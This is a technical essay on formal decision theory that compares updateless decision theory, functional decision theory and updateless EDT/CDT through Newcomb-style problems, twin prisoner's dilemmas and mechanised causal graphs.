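UDT 1.1 requires more information at the start, because the agent needs to know which inputs are possible before it can list the functions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes this assumption explicit by taking the set of observations as given. An agent whose memory has no fixed limit has infinitely many possible inputs and therefore infinitely many functions to compare, and there may be no best one. Nesov responded that the formula defines what makes a decision optimal and need not describe how to compute it. A real agent could look for a good approximation.

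Nesov also doubted that a function from inputs to outputs could represent a strategy that interacts with its surroundings over several rounds. Dai replied that the input includes the agent's entire memory and current perceptions. Each round then has its own input, so a single function can cover them all.

### McAllister's objection

McAllister argued in a forum discussion with Dai and Nesov that the game did not require a new version of UDT. The definition of UDT 1.0 leaves M unspecified, and he found an M that makes the copies win. It is certain of the following:

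| If this copy returns | the other copy returns | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A on input 1 | B | 20 |
| B on input 1 | B | 0 |
| A on input 2 | A | 0 |
| B on input 2 | A | 20 |

The first copy returns A and the second returns B, so each copy's expectation about the other is correct. McAllister added that this M is also right about the outputs the copies do not return. If someone tampered with the first copy to make it return B, the second would still return B, and they would earn nothing.

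Nesov called this cheating. McAllister had worked out which outputs win and then written an M that recommends them. By the same method, he could have written an M that makes an agent choose the worst available action in any problem.

McAllister tried to answer this by stating conditions on M that do not mention which outputs win. First, M should assign probability 1 to a single outcome for each output. Second, the agent should receive the utility it expects. Third, if someone tampered with one of the outputs and changed nothing else, the result should be the one M predicted for that output. He went through the possible cases and found that only two versions of M satisfy all three conditions in this game. One leads to AB and the other to BA, so both win.

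The conditions require each copy to be right about the other's output and to treat it as fixed. Each copy's output must therefore be a best response to the other's, so the pair must be a Nash equilibrium. Neither AA nor BB is one, because either copy could gain by switching its output.

In the coin example, however, taking $10 on both sides is also a Nash equilibrium. An agent that always takes $10 can be certain that it will receive $10 if it does so and nothing if it switches on only one side. Its M satisfies all three conditions, but the agent still earns half of what it could. McAllister had already said that he was not optimistic about extending his conditions to other games, and that the third would probably need to be replaced with something subtler.

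Nesov thought that UDT 1.0 might solve the original game, because M depends on what the agent manages to prove with limited resources, and the details of its reasoning might shift the probabilities slightly one way. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would then have to treat "if S(1) is A, then S(2) is B" differently from "if S(1) is B, then S(2) is A", and he could find nothing in UDT 1.0 that would do so.

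Dai was not sure that McAllister's conditions met Nesov's objection, and asked whether they could be extended to agents with different preferences. He gave this game as an example, with the first agent's payoff listed first:

| | Second agent returns C | Second agent returns D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent returns C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent returns D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Dai did not know how to solve it, and UDT 1.1 doesn't solve it either. If each agent searches for the best pair of outputs by its own preferences, it selects the pair in which it returns D and the other returns C, so both return D and get nothing. Dai had presented UDT 1.1 as a straightforward fix only for agents that share both source code and preferences.

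McAllister's example shows that UDT 1.0 agents can win the game with two copies. But whether they win depends on M, and neither he nor Nesov gave a general method for constructing such an M. UDT 1.1 requires much less of M in this game. Once the agent supposes that it implements AB, it only has to run the world program to see that the outputs differ, without estimating what the other copy is likely to do.

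This advantage extends beyond breaking ties. In a later forum discussion, one contributor considered a version of UDT that uses proofs instead of probabilities. An experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press, and may give them different instructions. Both players receive $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. A player using UDT 1.0 looks for a proof that pressing a particular button in response to its instruction leads to a particular payoff. There may be no such proof, since the payoff also depends on the other player, who may have received a different instruction. A player using UDT 1.1 can prove that the policy of always obeying leads to $500. Another contributor objected that UDT 1.0 with probabilities avoids this difficulty, because obeying is better whatever the other player does. An agent would hesitate only if it thought that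 its own obedience made the other's less likely.

### Later versions

A UDT 1.0 agent that expects both copies to return A would do better to replace its code with a program that implements AB before the copies receive their numbers. A UDT 1.1 agent already implements AB, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself in this game. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents preserve their own properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of UDT.

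Some writers use the label UDT2 for a version that searches over algorithms instead of functions. Two algorithms can implement the same function but differ in ways that a list of functions leaves out, such as how long they take to run.

An agent that ranks functions still needs M, because in problems with predictors it has to judge how a predictor's output would vary with the function it chooses. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* treats policy selection as one of two insights behind UDT. The other is to evaluate an output by supposing that the agent's algorithm returns it and tracing the logical effects of this supposition as well as the causal ones. The paper describes two partial attempts to formalise UDT, but concludes that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm returned a given output.

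## Functional decision theory: a variable for what a function returns

UDT does not specify how to work out what would follow if an algorithm returned a given output. In FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a model of the world that contains a variable for the output of its own decision function. The agent evaluates each possible output by intervening on this variable, a method borrowed from CDT, in which the agent intervenes on its action.

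### The equation

The published definition of FDT is

FDT(P, G, x) = the a in A that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and A, x and the do operator have the same meanings as before. CDT chooses the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where ACT is the agent's physical action and OBS is what it observes.

P and G contain more than they do in CDT. P is a prior over mathematical facts as well as physical ones. For example, it includes a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048 and should put most of that variable's probability on 7336. Another variable stands for what FDT returns on the inputs P, G and x. G is a graph whose arrows represent logical and computational dependence as well as causation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output variable to both the agent's action and the prediction. If the function's output were different, both would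 be different, although neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

Setting the output therefore changes both the agent's action and the probability that the opaque box is full. Each output has the same expected value as the corresponding action does under EDT, so the agent takes one box.

Unlike an EDT agent, an FDT agent can evaluate an action it is certain not to take, because an intervention overrides whatever probability P gave to the output. This also explains why an FDT agent that is 99% sure the box is full does not take the extra $1,000. To evaluate two-boxing, it supposes that its decision function returns "two boxes", and under that supposition the box is probably empty.

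The do-operator stands in for a more general operation. Ideally, the agent could suppose that any logical sentence was true and see how everything else would change. For example, it could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are unproved conjectures in number theory). Nobody has a satisfactory definition of such an operation, so Yudkowsky and Soares require an input, G, that already records how a change in the function's output would affect everything else. They give no method for working out G from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

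### A variable named after its own model

The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears twice in the equation, with different meanings. On the left, it is the action that the agent ends up taking. Inside the do-operator, it is the name of a variable in the agent's model. Yudkowsky and Soares underline P, G and x in the second case to show that the contents of these inputs form part of the name. If x is "rainy", the name refers to FDT's output on the input "rainy". Writing Fₓ for the variable makes the equation easier to read:

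FDT(P, G, x) = the a in A that maximises E(V | do(Fₓ = a))

The agent computes its output with a model that mentions that output. This does not make the definition circular, because the agent can use the variable Fₓ without knowing its value, just as someone can write "let n be 6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. The calculation sets Fₓ to each action in turn and compares the results, without looking up the true value.

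The model's size is also puzzling, because the model contains Fₓ and the name of Fₓ contains a description of the model. If the name had to describe the model in full, the model would contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another, and so on.

Programmers avoid this regress with quining, which lets a program reproduce its own text without storing a full copy of it. An English example is the instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction, although the quoted part is only half of it. Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938 gives the general result that, for any computable procedure that takes a program's text and some further input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text and that input. A designer can therefore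 write FDT as though its own description were available to it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the same technique for a version of UDT that receives its own source code as an input.

Because P is part of the variable's name, two agents that both follow FDT can correspond to different variables. This matters in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and tends to give them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The probability of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it.

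Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as determining which of two utility functions the agent has, and hence which of two models it uses. Each model has its own output variable, so the lesion also determines which variable controls the agent's action. The agent cannot tell which model it is using. If an agent with the lesion assigns probability p to having it, the variable for agents with the lesion controls its action with probability p. Setting this variable to "smoke" adds $1,000 × p to the agent's expected utility and leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, so the agent smokes. The output for people without the lesion keeps its original probability, even though the same theory produces both outputs. The example is strange because it requires an agent that doesn't know its own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using it.

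### Responding to an observation

CDT and FDT also differ in what they do with x. When the observation changes from x to y, a CDT agent keeps intervening on the same variable, ACT, but conditions on OBS = y instead of OBS = x. An FDT agent conditions on neither. It stops intervening on Fₓ and intervenes on F_y instead. In the transparent Newcomb problem, this gives:

| Theory | What the agent sees | Variable it sets | Fact it conditions on |
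|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Full box | ACT | OBS = full |
| CDT | Empty box | ACT | OBS = empty |
| FDT | Full box | F_full | None |
| FDT | Empty box | F_empty | None |

The FDT agent's graph contains both F_full and F_empty, and the prediction determines which of them controls the action. An agent that sees a full box sets F_full and remains as uncertain about F_empty as before. The expected values of the four policies show that setting F_full to "one box" is better whatever the value of F_empty, so the agent can choose correctly without knowing what it would do with an empty box.

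An agent that sees an empty box sets F_empty instead, and takes both boxes.

Even when an FDT agent can see that the box is full, it evaluates two-boxing by imagining a situation in which the box is probably empty, because the FDT equation does not contain OBS = x. However, the formula Yudkowsky and Soares print for this problem does contain OBS = full. If the agent conditioned on that, it would take both boxes, as CDT and EDT agents do. Their calculation includes the cases where the box is empty, so the extra term must be a slip.

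### Maximising over actions and over policies

The published equation maximises over actions. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that maximises over policies, which makes a difference in certain problems with several agents but not in any problem in their paper. They don't write it out, but the obvious form has two steps:

π* = the function π: X → A that maximises E(V | do(F = π))

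The agent does π*(x)

F is now a single variable whose value is an entire policy. Its name includes P and G but not x, which enters only in the second step. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* had already outlined this procedure for UDT, using a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm.

The two versions differ in the game where one copy of an agent receives the number 1, another receives 2, and they earn money only if they return different letters. The published equation gives each input its own variable, F₁ and F₂, and G must specify whether changing one changes the other.

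If G has no arrows between F₁ and F₂, setting F₁ leaves F₂ unchanged, and the copies can fail in the same way as UDT 1.0 agents. They win if P already assigns probability 1 to F₁ being A and F₂ being B, as in McAllister's solution, or to the reverse. But P is an input to the equation, so the equation cannot explain how the agent came to have such a helpful prior.

Adding arrows does not solve the problem. If F₁ and F₂ both depend on some earlier computation C, intervening on F₁ removes the arrow from C to F₁, so F₂ does not change. An arrow from F₁ to F₂ would let the first copy's output affect the second's, but the second's could not affect the first's, because graphs of this kind cannot contain loops. Nothing in the game justifies this asymmetry between the inputs.

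If F is a single variable whose value is a function, G needs only an arrow from F to each copy's action. Setting F to the function that returns A on 1 and B on 2 fixes both actions. G no longer has to relate the two outputs, because both are part of F's value.

### Guards and inmates

A forum post called *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that the published version of FDT also fails in a prisoner's dilemma between clones. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The post's version randomly makes one clone a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role:

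| | Inmate cooperates | Inmate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Guard cooperates | Guard 4, inmate 3 | Guard −4, inmate 5 |
| Guard defects | Guard 6, inmate −5 | Guard 0, inmate −1 |

The agent has separate variables for its output as a guard and as an inmate. A function can return different actions for the two roles, so neither variable depends on the other in the post's diagram. The post concludes that each clone will treat the other's action as fixed and defect. They get 0 and −1, although a policy of cooperating in both roles would have given them 4 and 3. An agent that knew it was about to play this game would therefore prefer not to follow FDT. After a commenter pointed to the footnote about policies, the post's author agreed that maximising over policies seems to solve the problem.

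However, the published equation does not lead to defection if the agent calculates from a prior in which it could have either role. Setting F_guard to "cooperate" then has two effects. It changes what the agent does if it is the guard, and it changes what the clone does if the agent is the inmate. Let r be the probability that F_inmate is "cooperate". Averaging the agent's payoffs over the two roles gives

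Cooperate as guard: 3.5r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 3r

Defect as guard: 0.5r − 0.5(1 − r) = r − 0.5

Cooperating is better by 1 + 2r, and the calculation for F_inmate has the same form. The agent therefore cooperates in either role without ranking policies. The post says it assumes FDT evaluates outcomes from the prior, but its argument for defection works only if a guard counts only the guard's payoff, which amounts to conditioning on being the guard.

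Ranking policies would not help an agent that conditioned on its role. A guard's favourite policy would be "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate", which gives the guard 6, and an inmate's would be the reverse, which gives the inmate 5. If each clone chose its favourite policy and carried out its own part, both would defect. So the guard and inmate need to calculate from the prior, while the two copies with different numbers also need to rank policies.

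### Is UDT(s) an action or a policy?

Policy selection can cause confusion over what a formula returns. In 2014 Daniel Hintze gave a formula for UDT 1.1 in which s stands for sense data, meaning the agent's observation. In outline, it is

UDT(s) = the f that maximises Σ P(o, supposing that UDT is f) · U(o), over all outcomes o

A participant in a later forum discussion noticed that the two sides of the equation for UDT(s) have different types. Hintze describes a decision procedure as taking sense data and outputting an action, so UDT(s) should be an action. But f ranges over functions from sense data to actions, so the right-hand side is a policy.

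We can repair the formula in two ways. One is to accept that UDT(s) is a policy and apply it to s, which gives the action UDT(s)(s). The other is to remove s from the left-hand side, so that UDT is the policy and UDT(s) is the action it returns.

If the search doesn't use s, the second repair is right. The first repair would still lead to the correct action, but UDT(s) would be the same policy for every s, so the first s in UDT(s)(s) would be redundant. In the game with two copies, for example, UDT(1) and UDT(2) would both be the function that returns A on 1 and B on 2. The second repair is right for UDT 1.1, which chooses its policy before it looks at its input.

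If the search used s, we would need to write UDT(s)(s), and the policies it found might not describe the agent's behaviour. In the guard and inmate game, an agent that conditioned on its role would choose "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate" when it was the guard, and "cooperate as guard, defect as inmate" when it was the inmate. It would therefore defect in both roles, which is a policy it never chose.

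A small disadvantage of the second repair is that "UDT" now refers to both the search and the policy it finds. Including the prior in the notation removes the ambiguity. In this curried form of a decision theory, UDT(P) is the policy and UDT(P)(s) is the action. For the version of FDT that maximises over policies, the corresponding expressions are FDT(P, G) and FDT(P, G)(x).

### Searching over replacement functions

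Given its inputs, FDT returns one particular action as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Whenever the agent evaluates a different action, it supposes something logically false. Maximising over policies doesn't avoid this, since the search returns only one policy and the agent must suppose that the search returns a different one each time it evaluates an alternative.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that might seem to avoid such suppositions. An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if it used a function other than its actual decision function d, rather than what would happen if d had a different output. It estimates how much utility it would get by implementing each of a set of functions f₁, f₂, … in place of d, and imitates the best. The set does not include d. One can suppose without contradiction that a machine that runs d runs f₁ instead.

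The difficulty reappears in Newcomb's problem. Let f₁ take one box and f₂ take two, and suppose the predictor has already predicted what d will do. If the agent imagines replacing only the function that it runs itself, the prediction still depends on d, so the box has the same probability of being full under f₁ and f₂. The agent then imitates f₂ for the extra $1,000. To get FDT's answer, it would have to suppose that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f₁ or f₂. At least one of these suppositions misdescribes what d returns, so the agent is again reasoning from a logical falsehood.

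FDT′ could avoid the contradiction by having the agent imagine that it had used f₁ since before the prediction, because a predictor that examined the agent would then have examined f₁. But FDT′ would still recommend defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against a distant copy that runs d, because the copy runs d however early the agent replaces its own function. FDT recommends cooperating, because both players' actions depend on the same output.

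*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how reasoning from a falsehood can lead to a wrong recommendation. It describes a form of UDT that looks for proofs of statements such as "if the algorithm returns π, the outcome is o", starting with the best outcome. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose we use this method to find the best output for a program that always returns Low, where High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that the program does not return Med, so we can also prove that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. The method may therefore recommend Med.

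The method is safer when the algorithm evaluates itself. If there were a proof that the algorithm does not return π, the search could use it to prove that π leads to the best outcome. The algorithm would then return π, contradicting the first proof. So if the proof system is consistent, the search cannot go wrong by using such a proof. It may still find no useful proof, especially when the outcome depends on chance.

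Yudkowsky and Soares regard the need to suppose falsehoods as a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if the algorithm returned something else. But nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so the analogy works best for an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do. An FDT agent that is already sure it will one-box must still judge what would happen if it two-boxed, and it relies on G to do so.

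## Separating the decision from the decision rule in causal graphs

An FDT agent sets a variable that stands for one output of its decision function, or for the whole function. MacDermott and colleagues represent the action and the function that produces it as separate nodes in the same causal graph. EDT, CDT and FDT differ in which node the agent supposes to have a given value, whether it conditions or intervenes on that node, and whether it also conditions on its observation.

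### Mechanised causal graphs

The arrows in an ordinary causal graph show which variables affect which, but not how. A mechanised causal graph adds this information by giving each ordinary variable V one extra parent, its mechanism Ṽ, whose value is the probability distribution of V given V's other direct causes. For a decision D, those other causes are the agent's observations, so the mechanism D̃ is the decision rule, which fixes how the agent responds to each observation. If there is only one decision and the agent doesn't randomise, D̃ is the policy π, and D is the action π(x) that the agent takes when it observes x.

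*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Trying to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse's rule is to go right. Suppose someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time. This lasting change is an intervention on the mechanism that governs the cheese. If the mouse has many trials to learn about it, its rule changes to going left, so the graph has an arrow from that mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. But if someone interferes with a single trial, after the mouse has settled on its rule, they intervene on an ordinary variable, and the mouse still tries to go right.

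Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed these graphs for games with several players in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). In their version, arrows between mechanisms point only into decision rules, because players adapt to the game and to each other. Representing Newcomb's problem requires an arrow from a decision rule to the mechanism of a prediction, which MacDermott and colleagues allow.

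### Three operations on Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has three ordinary variables: the decision D, the prediction Y and the utility U. Arrows run from D and Y to U, since the payoff depends on both. There is no arrow between D and Y, because the decision comes too late to affect the prediction and the agent can't see what the predictor predicted. Yet D and Y agree 99% of the time, so something must connect them. In an ordinary causal graph, this would be an extra variable for the agent's predisposition. In the mechanised graph, an arrow from D̃ to Ỹ is enough, because what the predictor predicts depends on the agent's rule. The rule therefore affects the payoff by two routes:

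D̃ → D → U

D̃ → Ỹ → Y → U

Suppose the agent initially thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely to be its rule. The opaque box is then full with probability ½.

If the agent conditions on D being "one box", it infers that its rule is to take one box, and hence that the predictor probably filled the box. The information travels backwards from D to D̃ and then forwards to Y. If the agent instead intervenes on D, it cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the action carries no information about the rule and the probability of a full box stays at ½. If the agent intervenes on D̃, the change affects both the action and the prediction.

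| Operation | Box full, given one-boxing | Box full, given two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on D | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervene on D | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Intervene on D̃ | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem adds an arrow from Y to D. Conditioning on a full box blocks the path through the prediction, so CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. FDT agents take one because they do not condition on the full box.

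### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against an opponent with identical source code. The agent knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both players, but the only way it can find out what that policy does is to decide. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, use these payoffs for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each point lost is a year in jail:

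| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −5 |
| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

With these payoffs, an EDT agent that faces its twin expects −1 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects, so it cooperates. A CDT agent treats the probability p that the twin cooperates as fixed. Defecting is then better by 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p, so the CDT agent defects.

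MacDermott and colleagues point out that intervening on an agent's decision rule could mean two things. The agent might suppose that only its own copy of the code had compiled differently. The source code is then a common cause of the agent's policy and its twin's, and the intervention cuts the arrow from the code to the agent's policy without changing the twin's policy. Or the agent might suppose that the code had compiled differently wherever anyone ran it. An arrow then runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, and both change together. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of graph a logical-causal model. FDT uses such a graph, so an FDT agent cooperates.

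An agent that intervenes on its policy in the physical graph defects against its twin, because the twin's policy is not downstream of its own. So choosing a policy instead of an action is not enough for cooperation. The same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the prediction is physically downstream of its policy. But if the predictor read the source code before it was compiled and never examined the agent, the code would be a common cause of the policy and the prediction, just as it is of the twins' policies, and the agent would take both boxes.

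### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues sort theories along two axes. A theory may be evidential, causal or functional, depending on whether it conditions, intervenes in a physical causal graph, or intervenes in a logical-causal one. It may also be updateful or updateless. Updateful theories choose D and condition on the observation x, and updateless theories choose D̃ and don't condition on x. This gives six quantities to maximise:

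- EDT: E(U | D = a, x)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = a), x)
- Updateful FDT: E(U | do(D = a), x), in a logical-causal graph
- Updateless EDT: E(U | D̃ = π)
- Updateless CDT: E(U | do(D̃ = π))
- FDT: E(U | do(D̃ = π)), in a logical-causal graph

In updateful FDT, the arrow between D̃ and D points the other way, so that choosing an action changes the rule, and with it anything else that depends on the rule. The verdicts are as follows:

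| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(At one point MacDermott and colleagues write that CDT one-boxes in the transparent problem, but this is a slip.)

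Updateless EDT and FDT agree on all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think that the two diverge only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The advantage of updateless EDT is that an agent can get the probabilities it needs by observing which rules similar agents follow and how well they do. CDT would require an experiment that randomly assigns actions to similar agents in a way no predictor could foresee, and updateless CDT would require one that randomly assigns decision rules. FDT requires knowing the effects of a logical intervention, and nobody knows what experiment would reveal them.

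It is unclear where UDT belongs in this scheme. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended it to be evidential, but they prefer to class it with FDT because the two seem meant to capture the same kind of dependence. LessWrong's entry *updateless decision theory* quotes Nate Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs and hopes instead for an account based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. On that description, UDT is closer to updateless EDT, except that the agent conditions on a fact about an algorithm's output.

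### Changing the node and dropping the observation

MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent must both replace D with D̃ and stop conditioning on x if it is to act as it would have precommitted to act. For example, a CDT or EDT agent about to face the transparent Newcomb problem would choose to commit itself to one-boxing when it sees a full box.

Choosing the decision rule D̃ instead of the decision D doesn't help here if the agent still conditions on its observation. Suppose the agent sees a full box, conditions on it, and then ranks all four policies. The two that take both boxes when the box is full are worth $1,001,000 and the other two are worth $1,000,000, so the agent still takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which such an agent would act differently if it chose D̃ instead of D.

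Their claim holds whenever, given the agent's observation x, its policy affects the payoff only through the action it takes. Ranking policies then amounts to ranking the actions they return for x. This condition holds in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent already knows what is in the box, and in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails.

In the original Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing relevant and so has nothing to update on. Yet CDT takes two boxes and updateless CDT takes one. The two theories disagree only because they intervene on different nodes in the causal graph, so the name "updateless" is misleading here.

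The game in which two copies of an agent receive different numbers, and win if they return different letters, is a counterexample for functional theories. If a copy conditions on having received the number 1 and then ranks functions, the function that returns A on 1 and B on 2 is still worth 20, because the number is no evidence of whether the two outputs will differ. The copies therefore win, as UDT 1.1 agents do. Copies that choose only their own outputs can fail, like UDT 1.0 agents, whether or not they condition on their numbers.

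A forum contributor classifies decision theories by what they rank (actions, policies or algorithms), whether they update, and whether their suppositions are causal, evidential or logical. UDT 1.0 and the published version of FDT rank actions, while UDT 1.1 and the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer rank policies. All four use logical suppositions and do not update. Timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, ranks actions and uses logical suppositions, but it does update. Updateful FDT, which MacDermott and colleagues believed to be new, has the same classification.

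Keeping the dimensions apart shows that each matters in a different problem. For a theory that uses logical suppositions, the results are:

| What the agent chooses | Conditions on its observation? | Transparent Newcomb, full box | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output for its own observation | Yes | Two boxes | Depends on its beliefs about the other copy |
| The output for its own observation | No | One box | Depends on its beliefs about the other copy |
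| The whole policy | Yes | Two boxes | Win |
| The whole policy | No | One box | Win |

On the two-axis scheme, the second and fourth rows are the same theory. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the published version of FDT selects only the output for the current observation, and say they treat it as selecting the whole rule for simplicity. Their graph has nodes for the physical action and the whole function, but not for the function's output on a single observation. To represent UDT 1.0, we would have to split D̃ into one variable for each observation, like F₁ and F₂ in the published version of FDT.

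### Why the prediction must depend on the rule

In some versions of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent will take one box, but the problem doesn't specify whether the agent would see a full or an empty box when making that choice. Consider an agent that takes one box only if the second box is empty. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent takes both. If it predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes one. The prediction is wrong either way, so the agent's policy contradicts the stipulation that the predictor is reliable.

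For each policy, we can ask which contents of the box would make the prediction correct:

| Policy | Action if full | Action if empty | Contents that make the prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One box | One box | Full |
| Always take two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | Empty |
| One-box only if full | One box | Two boxes | Full or empty |
| One-box only if empty | Two boxes | One box | None |

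The third policy is a problem too, because the description of the game doesn't determine what the agent will find in the box.

The agent sees the prediction, so the causal graph has an arrow from Y to D. If the prediction depends on the decision itself, the graph also has an arrow from D to Y, which creates a cycle. Hammond and colleagues note that a cyclic causal model may have many solutions or none, which is what happens with the last two policies. Avoiding causal language does not solve the problem. We could say only that the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of cases where it takes two, but an agent that one-boxes only when the box is empty would make this false too.

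MacDermott and colleagues mention that Christopher Meacham handled the difficulty by banning such policies. They instead make every accurate prediction depend on the decision rule rather than the decision. In the version with 99% accuracy, the predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. This is a fact about the decision rule D̃, so the arrows run from D̃ to Ỹ to Y to D, with no cycle. If an agent one-boxes only when the box is empty, the predictor will normally leave the box empty, because the agent would take both boxes if it were full. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction was still correct, because it concerned what the agent would do with a full box, which it never saw.

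A commenter on the LessWrong post *a short note on udt* gives a similar treatment of a driver who predicts perfectly and gives a stranded traveller a lift to town only if the traveller would pay on arrival. A traveller who would not pay never reaches town, but the driver must still predict what that traveller would do there. The driver must therefore predict the response to an input that the traveller will never receive.

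*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds this dependence on the policy into a computer experiment. The agent chooses a policy that takes one box with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The prediction is correct with probability α whether the agent is certain to one-box or certain to two-box. If α is ½, the prediction is a coin toss that doesn't depend on the policy. The agent in the experiment consistently found the optimal policy.

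### Interventions before and after others choose

In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on who knows about it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that happen before the players choose their policies, so that the players can adapt, from interventions that happen afterwards. Mishra and colleagues extend this to interventions that only some players can see, and apply it to commitment. In one of their examples, a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R, with the leader's payoff listed first:

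| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader sets its decision rule to B and the follower learns of this before choosing, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues say 2, but that is the leader's payoff for T when the follower plays L.) The leader makes the same intervention on its own rule in both cases, but the intervention helps the leader only if the follower can respond to it.

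The predictor in Newcomb's problem is in a similar position to the follower. Intervening on D̃ makes one-boxing better only if the prediction responds to the intervention, and 99% accuracy in the past does not guarantee that it would. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, studies this using a variable for an agent's decision theory, which he compares to D̃. He measures a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it.

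Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which switching the population from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing. CDT agents gain x by taking both boxes and lose zΔ on average because the predictor fills fewer boxes. CDT therefore does better if

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so EDT does better if the switch changes the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. However, this change, Δ, could be zero even if the predictor is usually right. A predictor that relied only on age, sex and education might do well in the existing population, but teaching people a new decision theory would not change its predictions. One that relied on eye movements or neural activity might detect the difference.

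Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that realistic predictors would exploit statistical patterns, and that a participant facing one should take both boxes. Neal requires that participants have ample time to deliberate after the boxes are filled and be free to change their minds. In terms of these graphs, the rule a participant finally acts on need not be the one the predictor detected, and changing the later rule does not affect the earlier prediction. Even an agent that intervenes on its decision rule would then take both boxes, if it regards that rule as the one it settles on while deliberating.

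Neal makes an exception for predictors that are almost never wrong. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a participant can't tell whether they are real or simulated, and their choice may determine whether the box is full. Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box in that case.

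## When two choices are outputs of one function

When an agent supposes that its policy is different, it has to work out what else would be different. Its responses to other observations may change, because a policy specifies all of them. The behaviour of a copy, a twin or a predictor may change too, but only if it depends on the same policy.

Consider again the game in which two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2 and win if they return different letters. Let F be a variable for the whole function, and suppose that F returns A on 1 and B on 2. Then F(2) is B by definition, but the second player returns B only if it evaluates F. If it runs an unrelated function g, it returns g(2) whatever F is. Suppose the first player thinks that the second runs F with probability s and otherwise picks a letter at random. Returning A on 1 and B on 2 is then worth

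20 × (s + ½(1 − s)) = 10 + 10s

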